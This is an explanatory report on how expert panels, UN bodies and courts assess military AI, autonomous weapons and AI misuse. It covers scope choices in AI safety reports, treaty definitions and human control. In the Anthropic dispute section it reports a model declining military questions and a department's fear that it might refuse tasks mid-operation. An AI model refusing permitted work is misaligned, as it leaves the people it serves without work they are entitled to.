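# How expert reports assess military uses, autonomous weapons and misuse of advanced AI

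## What is being assessed, and by whom

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that works out from data how to produce predictions, text, images, decisions or actions. Since 2023, governments, the United Nations and research institutes have commissioned expert reports on the harm that the most capable systems could do. Some cover military uses, including weapons that pick their own targets, software that advises commanders, and AI in the systems that control nuclear arms. Others cover people who might use a commercial chatbot to write malicious code or plan a biological attack. The reports differ a good deal in who wrote them, what evidence the writers could use and whether anyone had to agree with the result.

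Most of the civilian reports concern general-purpose AI, which the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) defines by its ability to perform, or adapt to perform, a wide variety of tasks. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, are the most familiar example. Narrow AI does one job, such as spotting vehicles in drone footage. Evidence about one kind does not apply to the other. For example, an assessor cannot use a test of a chatbot's knowledge of virology to judge whether a drone can distinguish an ambulance from an armoured car.

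### Four subjects that are often run together

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action, though states dispute the exact wording. Its sensors search an area, and it strikes when what they detect matches a stored description of a target. The person who launched it may therefore not know what it will hit, or when or where. *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (News, 2026) puts this point at the centre of the debate. A drone whose remote pilot chooses every target is not an autonomous weapon. An autonomous weapon does not have to contain AI, since a device that fires at anything with the right radar signature can run on simple rules. Diplomats usually use the term "lethal autonomous weapon systems", or LAWS.

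Decision support systems propose targets, plans or priorities to a person who formally decides. The best-known examples are Lavender and The Gospel, which the Israeli army used to help identify suspected targets in Gaza. Journalists reported that such tools generated lists of people and helped to select military objectives. Prompt Media's *ONU discută reglementarea armelor autonome bazate pe inteligență artificială* (2026) warns against automatically treating them as autonomous weapons, since a person decides whether to strike. But automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output without enough scrutiny, can reduce that decision to clicking a button. A hurried officer using a decision support system might then carry out much the same attacks as an autonomous weapon would, even though the two are classified differently in law.

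Persi Paoli, Afina and colleagues (2025) argue in *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* that AI can help commanders analyse a battlefield faster and could improve compliance with international humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict. This law requires attackers to distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid civilian harm out of proportion to the military gain, and take precautions. For instance, software could build a detailed proportionality assessment into the planning of a strike.

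AI in nuclear command and in military cyber operations raises a different worry, mainly escalation, which is a rise in the violence or scope of a conflict, up to nuclear use. Nuclear command, control and communications are the sensors, links and procedures through which leaders learn of an attack and order a response. AI could be used there long before any launch order, for example to sort early-warning data. Cyber operations attack or defend computer networks. A false warning and ten minutes to react might be enough to cause escalation, even if no machine fires on anyone. In December 2025 the UN General Assembly demanded that humans keep control of nuclear command systems, including those that integrate AI. According to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025), 118 states voted in favour, 44 abstained, and nine, including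 the United States, Russia, Britain and France, voted against.

Misuse by people outside armed forces means that criminals, terrorists or lone individuals deliberately use AI to cause harm. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) divides it into criminal content such as scams and blackmail, manipulation of opinion, cyberattacks, and biological and chemical weapons. Assessors try to determine the uplift, which is how much more a person can do towards a harmful goal with AI than with other available means, such as a search engine and a textbook. In 2025 several companies released new models with extra safeguards because they could not rule out, from their tests, that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. This is a weak finding, and much of the argument over misuse is about how to get a stronger one.

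These subjects overlap. Bengio and colleagues report that groups associated with states, as well as ordinary criminals, use AI tools in cyber operations. The UN human rights office has warned that armed groups and criminal organisations could acquire autonomous weapons. The meaning of "military" also varies by country. Persi Paoli and colleagues note that some states count policing, border control or disaster relief among the tasks of their armed forces, while others use the word only for the battlefield. Whoever commissions an assessment has to decide which subject such cases belong under, preferably before the writing starts.

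### Hazard, likelihood, severity and risk

When front steps ice over in winter, the ice is the hazard, the thing that can cause harm. Likelihood is the chance that the harm happens within a stated period, and severity is how bad it would be. Risk combines likelihood and severity.

Suppose that in any one winter there is a 1 in 5 chance that somebody slips and bruises a knee, and a 1 in 500 chance that somebody breaks a hip. "How likely is an accident?" has no single answer until someone names the accident. Now suppose that the bruise costs one day of normal life and the broken hip 200. A common way to express risk is to multiply each likelihood by its severity and add the results:

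expected loss = (1/5 × 1 day) + (1/500 × 200 days) = 0.2 + 0.4 = 0.6 days per winter.

The rare outcome contributes twice as much as the common one. Salt on the steps lowers the likelihood of both, and a rubber mat at the bottom lowers the severity.

Multiplying likelihood by severity works for falls on steps because hospitals see enough broken hips to provide a record to count from. No such record exists for a nuclear war that starts with a software error. If two experts differ by a factor of a thousand on the likelihood, their estimates of the risk differ by the same factor, however carefully they have worked out the severity. Some assessors therefore report likelihood and severity separately instead of multiplying them.

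The reports use these terms more loosely. Bengio and colleagues use "emerging risks" for risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities, including both documented harms and uncertain ones that could be severe. Strictly speaking, a chapter heading such as "Biological and chemical risks" names a group of hazards rather than risks, because it doesn't give their likelihood and severity.

### Four kinds of assessor

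The two scientific synthesis panels read existing research and set out what it supports and where scientists disagree. One is the *International AI Safety Report*, which grew out of a summit the British government held at Bletchley Park in November 2023 and is chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. More than 30 people write it. Over 30 countries and international organisations nominate advisers, who comment on drafts but do not control them. The other is the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the UN Scientific Panel). Under the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), its 40 members serve three-year terms in a personal capacity. No more than two may share a nationality or an affiliation, none may work for the UN, and all must disclose conflicts of interest. Both panels inform policy without recommending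 any, and neither covers military uses.

The two groups have separate mandates but are not fully independent of each other. Bengio also co-chairs the UN panel, with the journalist Maria Ressa. Two other panel members, Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf, were senior advisers to the 2026 *International AI Safety Report*. The groups also draw on largely the same literature, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two independent groups would be.

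Groups of state delegates instead negotiate wording that governments can accept. The Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) on lethal autonomous weapons works under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with 128 parties that already has rules on mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Despite the group's name, its members are national delegations, some of which bring lawyers, military officers and engineers. They decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a sentence. The GGE's chair, Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands, presented its latest report in September 2026 at a preparatory meeting for the next CCW review conference. In the United Nations transcript, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, he lists the report's topics as a description of the weapons, the application of humanitarian law, human judgement and control, measures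 to reduce risk, and accountability. Austria's delegate welcomed the result but complained that a few delegations had brought fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had been lost. An omission from such a text is poor evidence that a danger is small, because it may mean only that one government objected.

Commissions and institutes don't need governments to sign their reports, and most of them make recommendations. The Global Commission on Responsible AI in the Military Domain is an independent body that grew out of the first summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), a series that the Netherlands and South Korea began in 2023. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) publishes a yearbook on arms and arms control. The UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) is autonomous within the UN and relies on voluntary contributions.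 Microsoft and seven states, including the Netherlands and South Korea, support the programme behind its 2025 report on military AI. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which has a special role in humanitarian law, publicly supports a binding treaty that bans unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that directly target humans, as News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reported. These funding sources and public positions don't make the analysis wrong, but readers should know about them.

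Other bodies rank many hazards against each other. A national risk register is a government's list of emergencies that could strike the country, from floods to pandemics, usually scored for likelihood and impact. The World Economic Forum, the foundation behind the Davos meetings, publishes a yearly report based on a survey about global risks. Forecasting groups collect probabilities from specialists and practised forecasters; Bengio and colleagues drew on work by one of them, the Forecasting Research Institute, for their 2026 edition. A finance ministry with one budget for floods, epidemics and AI needs this kind of comparison. These comparisons lack depth, however, since AI may get only a page or a single survey question.

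| Body | Founder | Members | Subject | Recent report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| International AI Safety Report | Governments at the Bletchley summit, 2023 | Chair, over 30 writers, advisers from over 30 countries and organisations | Emerging risks of general-purpose AI | Second edition, February 2026 |
| UN Scientific Panel | UN General Assembly, 2025 | 40 experts in a personal capacity | Opportunities, risks and impacts of non-military AI | Preliminary report, July 2026 |
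| GGE | CCW states, 2016 | State delegations | Lethal autonomous weapons | Final report, September 2026 |
| Global Commission on Responsible AI in the Military Domain | REAIM summit, 2023 | Independent commissioners | Military AI | *Responsible by Design*, September 2025 |
| SIPRI | Swedish parliament, 1966 | Staff researchers | Arms, disarmament and security | Yearbook 2026 |
| UNIDIR | UN General Assembly, 1980 | Staff researchers | Disarmament and security | Report on military AI, 2025 |
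| ICRC | Henry Dunant and four others, 1863 | Staff, including lawyers and field delegates | Protection of people in war | Working paper for the GGE, 2026 |
| World Economic Forum | Klaus Schwab, 1971 | Staff, who survey outside experts | Global risks of all kinds | *Global Risks Report*, yearly |

### From 2014 to 2026

The military discussion is the older one. CCW states held informal expert meetings on autonomous weapons in 2014, 2015 and 2016 and then set up the GGE, as Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* recounts. The GGE began work in 2017. For several years, international talks on military AI dealt almost entirely with autonomous weapons. The first REAIM summit, in February 2023, widened the subject to all military uses of AI. The Bletchley summit that November focused on the most capable civilian systems, and from then on the two discussions ran in parallel.

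In December 2024 the General Assembly adopted its first resolution on military AI and asked the Secretary-General, António Guterres, to collect states' views on uses other than autonomous weapons. His report, published in June 2025, mostly summarises what respondents chose to tell him. Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, count 49 submissions to it, 31 of them from member states. A similar request about autonomous weapons a year earlier drew answers from 73 states. Bruun et al. suspect that more states answered that request because governments have more developed positions on the older subject.

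Civilian assessment of AI moved quickly in the meantime. The first *International AI Safety Report* appeared in January 2025 and the second in February 2026. The General Assembly created the UN Scientific Panel in August 2025. Minkara (2026) traces the idea for the panel to an advisory body that had spent nearly a year mapping the gaps in international discussions of AI. The panel's members took office in February 2026, and it released its preliminary report on 1 July. The United Nations (2026) announced the report as the first global, independent scientific assessment of AI, with findings in seven domains from economics to child safety, and promised a comprehensive report for 2027.

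The GGE adopted its final report on 4 September 2026, after 30 days of formal meetings over three years. In November the CCW's review conference had to decide what to do with it. According to A News, Guterres had wanted states to conclude a binding agreement by the end of 2026, and before the conference seven countries proposed opening negotiations. The conference instead gave the group until 2028 to "elaborate" a possible accord, with no commitment to binding rules, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026). The group may still recommend making the accord a binding protocol.

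## Setting the scope: why the main AI safety reports leave out military uses

Both scientific panels leave out military uses, and so do most other civilian reports on advanced AI. The stated reasons vary, and they affect how readers should interpret the omission. If a mandate excludes the subject, readers can't infer from the omission what the experts think of it, but a subject left out for lack of time can be added the next year.

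### Where the authors drew the line

The exclusion first appeared in May 2024 in the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024), the interim edition of what became the International AI Safety Report. The report covered only general-purpose AI, partly because its 75 contributors had about six months to complete it. It mentioned military AI only in the paragraph that set narrow AI aside. That paragraph noted that armed forces use narrow systems and gave lethal autonomous weapons as an example, adding that these are "a very small subset" of what militaries do with AI. The report left such topics out because other forums cover them.

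Eight months later, the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025) kept the passage but made three changes. It no longer gives the deadline as a reason, and it adds a sentence that leaves the scope of future reports open. It also drops the remark about the small subset, so autonomous weapons are now the only military example, and a reader could conclude that they make up most of military AI. Both editions use evidence about civilian narrow AI, such as biased hiring software, where it helps, so they never strictly excluded narrow AI. The existence of other forums was probably a bigger reason for leaving out military uses.

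Bengio and colleagues dropped the passage from the 2026 edition. They narrowed the report to emerging risks and listed in a footnote some of the subjects this removed, including bias, privacy and copyright. The footnote, scope statement and introduction don't mention armed forces, and no chapter deals with them. States do appear as attackers, because the report classes cyber operations by state-associated groups as malicious use. It can therefore cover an army's hackers who misuse a chatbot, but has no obvious place for the same army's planning staff who work with it.

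The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI leaves out military uses because General Assembly resolution 79/325 confines it to the non-military domain. The same limit applies to the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a UN forum for governments and others that the resolution set up. The panel concluded that it must also leave out chemical and biological misuse so far as this concerns the military domain. It kept misuse by non-state actors, which it lists among the subjects where the evidence does not yet allow confident conclusions. Its remit therefore covers a terrorist who asks a chatbot how to grow a pathogen, but not a military laboratory that asks the same question. The panel's statement on its mandate gives no rule for cases in between, such as an armed group that a government pays and equips.

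The Beijing-based World Internet Conference brings together technology companies, research institutes and other organisations. Its report *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) acknowledges that military applications bring risks and are an important part of AI safety governance, but leaves them out "in keeping with its research focus". This restates the report's scope without explaining it. The exclusion could not have been justified on technical grounds, because the report's definition of frontier AI includes models that act through robots and vehicles. The omission also affects the report's ratings of how ready 24 countries are to govern frontier AI, since a country could do well on the 22 indicators without having any rules for AI in its armed forces.

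The *Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), a research agenda from a conference in May 2026, covers general-purpose AI and excludes narrow systems such as self-driving cars. Its scope statement does not mention military use. However, the agenda includes autonomous drones where general-purpose AI could enable their use, and recommends testing in simulation whether general-purpose vision models could allow many actors to use and misuse them.

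The exclusions rest on three grounds: a mandate, the type of technology, or the authors' own choice. Each takes a different step to undo.

| Report | Ground for leaving military uses out | What would bring them in |
|---|---|---|
| Bengio, interim report, May 2024 | Type of technology, other forums, short deadline | A wider scope in a later edition |
| Bengio, first full report, January 2025 | Type of technology, other forums | A wider scope in a later edition |
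| Bengio and colleagues, second edition, February 2026 | Choice of focus, with no reason given for armed forces | A decision by the chair and writers |
| Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, July 2026 | Mandate | A new General Assembly resolution |
| Bengio and colleagues, Singapore Consensus, July 2026 | Type of technology, by implication | A wider agenda at the next conference |
| World Internet Conference, November 2026 | Choice of focus | A decision by the organisers |

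The writers' choices about scope can overlap with their mandate. In his foreword to the interim report, Bengio thanked the expert advisory panel for its comments, which he said initially shaped the scope. Government nominees therefore advised the writers on what the report would cover. Zeng Yi, who co-led the World Internet Conference report, sat on that panel as China's nominee.

### Is military AI narrow AI?

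The technological reason for leaving out military uses can be checked against the reports' own definitions. Bengio's 2025 definition of general-purpose AI includes models that have been adapted to a narrower set of tasks, and any systems built on them. If an army took a commercial language model, trained it further on old intelligence reports and used it only to summarise intercepted radio traffic, the product would look narrow but would still be general-purpose AI under this definition. Bengio and colleagues' 2026 edition also lists robotics and navigation systems as a type of general-purpose AI, along with chatbots and image generators, so a drone that ran on such a model would qualify too.

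Armed forces were already using these models when the first full report came out. The American company Anthropic says that its models have run on the US government's classified networks since June 2024, one month after the interim report and seven months before the full one. Anthropic has named intelligence analysis and cyber operations among the uses of its model, Claude. Bruun and colleagues record that the Trump administration, in its AI Action Plan of July 2025, called on the United States to "aggressively adopt AI within its Armed Forces". The plan is weaker evidence than the deployment because it is a statement of intent and covers all kinds of AI.

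The technological reason for leaving out military uses still holds for some systems, such as missiles that home in on a radar signature or drones that can only recognise vehicles. It no longer holds for intelligence, planning and cyber work. These are among the many other military uses that the 2024 text implied when it called autonomous weapons a small subset.

Read strictly, the 2024 and 2025 passages exclude only military uses of *narrow* AI. They leave unclear whether an army's use of a general-purpose model was in scope. The report covered general-purpose AI, but no chapter discussed this use.

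### The dispute between Anthropic and the Department of War

In February 2026, a contract dispute drew public attention to military uses of AI, which the main safety reports leave out. The US Department of War, as the Trump administration calls the Department of Defense, wanted to be free to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to let it be used for mass surveillance within the United States or for fully autonomous weapons.

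Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, argued in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* that without proper oversight such weapons cannot be relied upon for the critical judgement that trained troops exercise, and that the guardrails they need do not exist yet. He did not reject the weapons on principle, and wrote that he had offered to work with the department on making them more reliable but it had not accepted. As far as the company knew, its two exceptions had not delayed the armed forces' adoption of its models. He also wrote that the department had threatened to remove Anthropic from its systems and to designate it a "supply chain risk", a label that lets the government keep a supplier's products out of its contracts. In March Anthropic added that operational decisions belong to the military, and that the company's exceptions concerned broad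 areas of use.

Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, disagreed and accused Anthropic of duplicity, according to New Kerala's *Anthropic AI Defies US War Dept Over AI Ethics*. On 3 March he designated the company a supply chain risk under two separate laws. In court, the department said it feared that people might die if Claude refused to cooperate in the middle of an operation. Its evidence, as described in Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), was that researchers at one agency had put questions to Claude that it declined to answer, and that Anthropic had called a possible operation a breach of its terms of use. A commander has good reason to worry about software that may refuse a task under fire, whatever the motive behind its design. However, Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026)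 points out that Anthropic later resolved the refusals, and that the government dropped its claim that the company could manipulate the government version of Claude after deployment.

Two courts then reached opposite results on much the same facts. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin in California struck down the designation under the first law, which concerns the risk that an "adversary" will compromise a national security system. She found that Anthropic's products posed no meaningful threat to national security and called the designation unlawful retaliation (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the second law by two votes to one.

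The wording of the laws explains much of the difference. The second law covers risk from "any person", and according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*, the majority held that a supplier need not be hostile. The majority thought Anthropic's training of Claude could constrain military operations even if the company could not access the model afterwards. It also found that a refused contract term, rather than the company's public advocacy on AI safety, had prompted the order. The dissenting judge thought that this law, too, required malicious intent.

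Both rulings remain in force. The department may exclude Claude from its own systems and from contractors' work for it, but the California court's injunction blocks the broader designation. A spokesperson confirmed that the department had stopped using Anthropic's products, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI*. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer reported that Anthropic had challenged the Washington ruling by mid-November.

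The courts left open the technical questions that matter most to an assessor. The Washington judges considered only whether Hegseth's determination was reasonable, so they did not have to establish how often Claude refuses legitimate military tasks, how often it makes mistakes on them, or whether any language model is reliable enough to steer a weapon. A scientific panel could at least have collected what researchers know about these questions, but no panel had the subject in its scope, so the public learned about the refusals from a lawsuit.

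The case also shows that findings do not carry over unchanged from civilian to military use. The Singapore Consensus, by Bengio and colleagues, treats a model's refusal to help with a biological attack as a safeguard, whereas the department treated refusal as the hazard. Suppose a test finds that a model turns down 19 out of 20 questions about explosives. That result would please a police force worried about home-made bombs, but an army's bomb disposal unit would want a different model. A report therefore needs to say who will use the model, as well as how often it refuses, in order to assess the risk.

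### Reasons for leaving armed forces out, and the replies

Governments that disagree about military AI can still agree to study civilian uses together. The General Assembly adopted the terms of the UN Scientific Panel in August 2025 without a vote. In December it adopted a resolution on military AI by 167 votes to 5, with 5 abstentions. Bruun and colleagues list Israel, Russia and the United States among the five against, and Iran abstained. The panel has members from all four countries, which might have been harder to achieve if its mandate had included weapons.

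It is uncertain how much the exclusion achieved. The United States rejected the Global Dialogue in September 2025 and stayed away from its launch, even though the Dialogue, like the panel, excludes military uses. The 167 votes in favour suggest that most governments do not mind discussing military AI at the UN. The difficulty comes from a few states, including some of the most heavily armed.

Secrecy is a more practical obstacle. A panel that reviews research needs published work with methods that others can check, and Bengio lists a clear description of methods as one sign of a good source. Armed forces seldom publish tests of their targeting software, so a chapter about this software might have to rely on leaks, sales brochures and newspaper reports.

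However, AI companies also keep a great deal to themselves. The same 2025 report describes an information gap between the companies and everybody else, but it still covers their models and points out where evidence is missing. It could have done the same for armies. Military systems are harder to assess, since anyone can pay for access to a commercial chatbot and test it, but outsiders can't test a classified targeting system. Where an army uses a version of a commercial model, though, outsiders can test the civilian version and learn something about the military one.

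The appeal to other forums was sound for autonomous weapons, which diplomats had been discussing for ten years by 2024, but premature for the rest of military AI. When the interim report came out in May 2024, the General Assembly had not yet passed a resolution on the subject. The number of meetings has grown since then. The Assembly scheduled three days of informal exchanges on military AI in Geneva for June 2026, open to all UN members as well as researchers, companies and civil society. But Bruun and colleagues found that in 2025 many discussions of military AI other than autonomous weapons were still exploratory.

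Delegates at such meetings exchange positions, and nobody there has the task, as a scientific panel does, of reading several hundred studies and reporting what they support. Each forum also has its own limits. The GGE, for example, deals mainly with humanitarian law, which applies in armed conflict. When 96 states met in New York in May 2025 for separate consultations on autonomous weapons, many welcomed the chance to discuss police use and the spread of these weapons to armed groups.

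This division of labour neglects decision support systems most. They fall outside the GGE's core subject because a person formally decides, and outside the civilian panels' scope because that person is a soldier. Yet much of the relevant evidence is civilian. Bengio and colleagues discuss automation bias as a risk to human autonomy, and an officer reviewing a list of proposed targets is as prone to it as a doctor reviewing a proposed diagnosis. Military readers have to make that connection themselves. Leaving weapons to the arms control bodies seems defensible, but leaving out general-purpose models used in military headquarters is harder to justify. A page on which civilian findings carry over would take little work and require no secret information.

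Legislators have also left out military uses. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 exempts AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. If a supplier also sells a system for civilian purposes, the Act still applies to those uses. For a purely military system, an assessor in Europe cannot count on having the documents that the Act requires of civilian suppliers. But in October 2025 the European Commission made defence one of 11 flagship sectors in its strategy for spreading AI. Bruun and colleagues call this a departure from the EU's traditional separation of military and civilian AI.

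### How to read a scope statement

A report's scope statement is usually half a page near the front, and a reader can assess it by asking four questions. For example, a defence ministry might be considering buying a language model to read surveillance reports and propose targets to an officer. Its adviser has many AI safety reports and wants to know which are useful.

1. *Which actor?* Look for words such as "non-military", "non-state" and "malicious". The UN panel and the World Internet Conference drop out here, because the user is an army. Check the role as well as the name, since a report may cover soldiers as attackers but not as customers.

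2. *Which technology?* Find the definition and apply it to the model underneath, not to the finished product. The ministry's tool does one job, but it runs on a general-purpose model, so the tests in the *International AI Safety Report* have some bearing on it. They would have none if the tool were an image classifier that someone had built from scratch to find tanks.

3. *Which harm?* Here it is a strike on the wrong house. The closest match in the 2026 edition is the section on reliability, where Bengio and colleagues give fabricated information, flawed code and misleading advice as examples. The adviser can use it to learn how such models fail, but not to estimate how many people a failure would kill.

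4. *Who covers what is left out?* If the authors point to "other fora", find out which ones and look up their mandates. The GGE is a poor fit, because an officer approves each target. The UN Secretary-General's 2025 report on military AI does cover such tools, but it records opinions more than test results. The 2025 reports by the Global Commission and UNIDIR are better places to look. If nobody has assessed the tool's error rate with real officers at the screen, the ministry will have to commission that study itself before it buys.

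## Deciding what counts as an autonomous weapon

Anyone who wants to know how many autonomous weapons an army has, or how often they hit the wrong target, must first decide which weapons count as autonomous. Suppose that in one year an army fires 1,000 missiles at targets that soldiers have marked, and 10 of them hit the wrong target. It also launches 50 drones that look for targets themselves, and 5 of them hit the wrong target. If only the drones count as autonomous, the error rate is 5 in 50, or 10 per cent. If the missiles count too, because they steer themselves after launch, the rate is 15 in 1,050, or 1.4 per cent. Both rates are correct, but a minister who saw only one of them could not tell how much it depended on the definition.

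Some governments have chosen definitions that suit them. *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Lundgren and Wood, 2026) gives the example of the British Ministry of Defence, whose 2017 doctrine reserved the term "autonomous" for systems "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction", a very high bar for any machine of the time. In the same document, the ministry said that Britain had no fully autonomous weapons and did not intend to develop any. Lundgren and Wood suspect that the ministry designed the definition so that it could say this. A 2022 version is less strict.

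### "Lethal" and "identify"

Bruun and colleagues argue that two seemingly technical disputes over wording in the GGE in 2025 were partly about whose weapons a future agreement would cover.

One dispute was about the word "lethal". A few states, including China, Israel, Russia and the United States, insisted on keeping it because it is in the group's mandate and title. Most others wanted to delete it. They argued that lethality is an effect of using a weapon and not a property of the weapon, since a drone that hits a truck kills someone only if the truck is occupied. They also feared that the word would exclude weapons that injure people or destroy property without killing anyone. The ICRC suggested keeping the word but adding that a weapon does not fall outside the description merely because it has no lethal effects or because a particular use kills nobody. Israel and the United States at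 first supported this.

The other dispute was over whether the definition should include the word "identify". A drone's software might recognise two tanks among six vehicles (identifying possible targets), choose the nearer one (selecting) and dive at it (engaging). India, Japan and Singapore were among the states that wanted a definition to require all three abilities. They argued that a weapon cannot select what it has not identified, that humanitarian law's rule of distinction depends on identification, and that a definition without the word might cover ordinary guided missiles. Most other states, including New Zealand, Panama, Switzerland and the United Kingdom, replied that selecting a target already includes identifying it, so the extra word could only narrow the definition. The word matters most for weapons with crude sensors. For example, a mine that explodes under any heavy enough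 weight does not, on a strict reading, identify its target, so a definition that requires identification would exclude it.

### How much control a person must have

Many delegates would rather set a standard for the people who use a weapon than for the weapon itself. The older phrase for this standard is "meaningful human control", which Bruun and colleagues take to imply that a person makes constant, analytical decisions. The phrase was vague from the start, and Lundgren and Wood cite the scholar Heather Roff, who described it as a political concept designed to get states to the negotiating table. It may have served that purpose, but an assessor cannot measure it without further criteria. For example, an assessor could not tell from the phrase alone whether an operator who watches a screen for six hours with a stop button in reach has meaningful control.

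Other states have long held that the answer depends on the circumstances. The GGE's chair, In den Bosch, tried to reconcile the two camps with the phrase "context-appropriate human control and judgment", and most states accepted it. On the open sea, for instance, a ship's crew might control an automatic gun well enough by switching it on, limiting the directions in which it can fire and standing ready to stop it. The same arrangement would be reckless in a harbour with airliners overhead.

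The phrase also covers more than the moment of attack. The Lieber Institute's *Unity in Principle, Variation in Practice* describes France's position that people must exercise control while they develop and program a system and when they set its operating limits. An assessor who accepts this needs engineering records as well as an account of the strike. India and Israel had reservations about this breadth and asked whether the phrase would require control in every phase, from design to use.

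States also disagree about the phrase's legal status. Austria, Pakistan and the ICRC say humanitarian law already implicitly requires such control and judgement. The United States says they are useful guidance for complying with the law, but not a legal requirement. According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, the US delegation also opposed treating control and judgement as a single standard, because states understand the terms differently and combining them would leave even more room for interpretation. It wanted the group to spell out the existing rules in detail instead.

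Whether a lack of human control is itself unlawful affects what an assessor has to prove. Suppose a munition with no serious human supervision destroys an ammunition truck on an empty road. On Austria's view, the army may have broken the law through lack of control alone. On the American view, the army acted lawfully if the attack respected the rules of distinction, proportionality and precautions. An assessor can avoid taking sides by reporting both how much control the operators had and whether the attack met those three rules.

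### Prohibit some weapons, restrict the rest

A growing number of states favour a two-tier approach. The first tier would prohibit autonomous weapons that nobody can use in compliance with humanitarian law. The second would allow all others, subject to limits and requirements.

This makes it easier to agree on a broad definition, because a weapon that meets it is not automatically banned. A navy might admit that its defensive guns are autonomous weapons if it would then only have to test them properly. States may still disagree about where the boundary between the tiers lies. Russia, however, opposes extra rules of any kind. According to the United Nations transcript of a September 2026 meeting, its delegate saw no convincing argument for additional prohibitions or restrictions and said that each state should decide for itself how to exercise human control.

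The ICRC's proposed ban on autonomous weapons that target people would belong in the first tier. Its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) argues that it is difficult to imagine realistic combat in which such a weapon would not put civilians at serious risk, along with soldiers who are wounded or trying to surrender. For the second tier, it proposes limiting autonomous weapons to targets that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and radars. Its example is a civilian bus that an army borrows to move troops. The bus is a lawful target during the trip, but it may be carrying ordinary passengers again by the time the weapon finds it, whereas a tank would still be military. The drawback for armies is that they could not use these weapons against a lorry full of ammunition unless the lorry was built for military use.

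### What the group agreed in September 2026

The core of the GGE's final report is a "set of elements" for a possible agreement. UNODA (2026), the UN's disarmament office, lists the report as document CCW/GGE.1/2026/3.

Paragraph 25, as quoted by Lundgren and Wood, describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target" and of doing so "in a way that results in loss of life", without intervention by a human operator. The main sentence therefore satisfied both the states that wanted "identify" and those that wanted "lethal". States disputed the reference to loss of life until the final week. South Korea suggested adding lethal force to the sentence, and Ireland and Panama objected, according to the transcript in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026).

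The description is broader than it looks. A few hours before the adoption, in den Bosch read out the understandings on which the group had worked, and the United Nations transcript of that meeting is the best guide to the paragraph. He explained that the words "is capable of" apply to everything after them, including the manner of engagement. The test is therefore what a system can do. The group had considered proposals based on purpose and primary function but had not adopted them. A drone that could kill counts even if its owner only ever sends it against empty vehicles.

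Paragraph 25 also excludes a system from the description if the people who plan, decide on or carry out the attack have themselves determined a specific target or a "specific group of targets". In den Bosch gave the example of a particular formation those people have identified. The exclusion does not apply if they give the system only a category, such as "tanks", and leave it to decide which objects belong there.

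Several delegations disliked this part. Ireland called it a loophole, because the operator's original assessment becomes less reliable the longer a weapon operates and the further it travels. Bangladesh preferred "group of specific targets", to make clear that a person must have picked each one. In den Bosch's explanation partly addresses Bangladesh's concern, but it doesn't limit how much time may pass between the person's decision and the strike.

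According to in den Bosch's later summary, the elements on humanitarian law include prohibitions, and other elements require human judgement and control and specify how people are to exercise them. The measures to reduce risk apply throughout a weapon's life and are based on the principle that people must be able to understand its use and the effects to expect in different circumstances.

Earlier drafts went further. The Chair's text of December 2025 still restricted autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, but the July 2026 draft dropped this restriction and did not prohibit weapons that target people. The July draft did prohibit the use of autonomous weapons whose effects the user cannot anticipate and limit as humanitarian law requires, a prohibition the ICRC regarded as essential. On 3 September the Chair announced many further changes, none of which restored the ICRC's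 two points. He had also removed a paragraph that, according to Austria, dealt with manufacturing among other things. In the United Nations transcript, he explained that some delegations rejected "shall" as treaty language, while "should" might have weakened duties that states already had. Switzerland thought this revised draft kept the logic of the two tiers, but called it the minimum needed to move forward. After the final report was adopted, Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) called it "significantly watered down".

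The agreement did not settle the dispute over human control either. Before the adoption, Türkiye stated for the record that the references to control and human judgement create no new legal standard and do not require constant, direct control in every phase of use. It also said the elements should not become the basis of a binding treaty. An assessor can cite the elements as evidence of a shared vocabulary, but not as new law.

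### The Red Cross and Pentagon definitions

Most of the literature uses an older and simpler definition. The ICRC defines autonomous weapons as those with autonomy in the "critical functions" of selecting and engaging targets. The US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09 defines them as weapons that, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". Sari (2026) cites the directive's 25 January 2023 version, which Lundgren and Wood were still using in November 2026.

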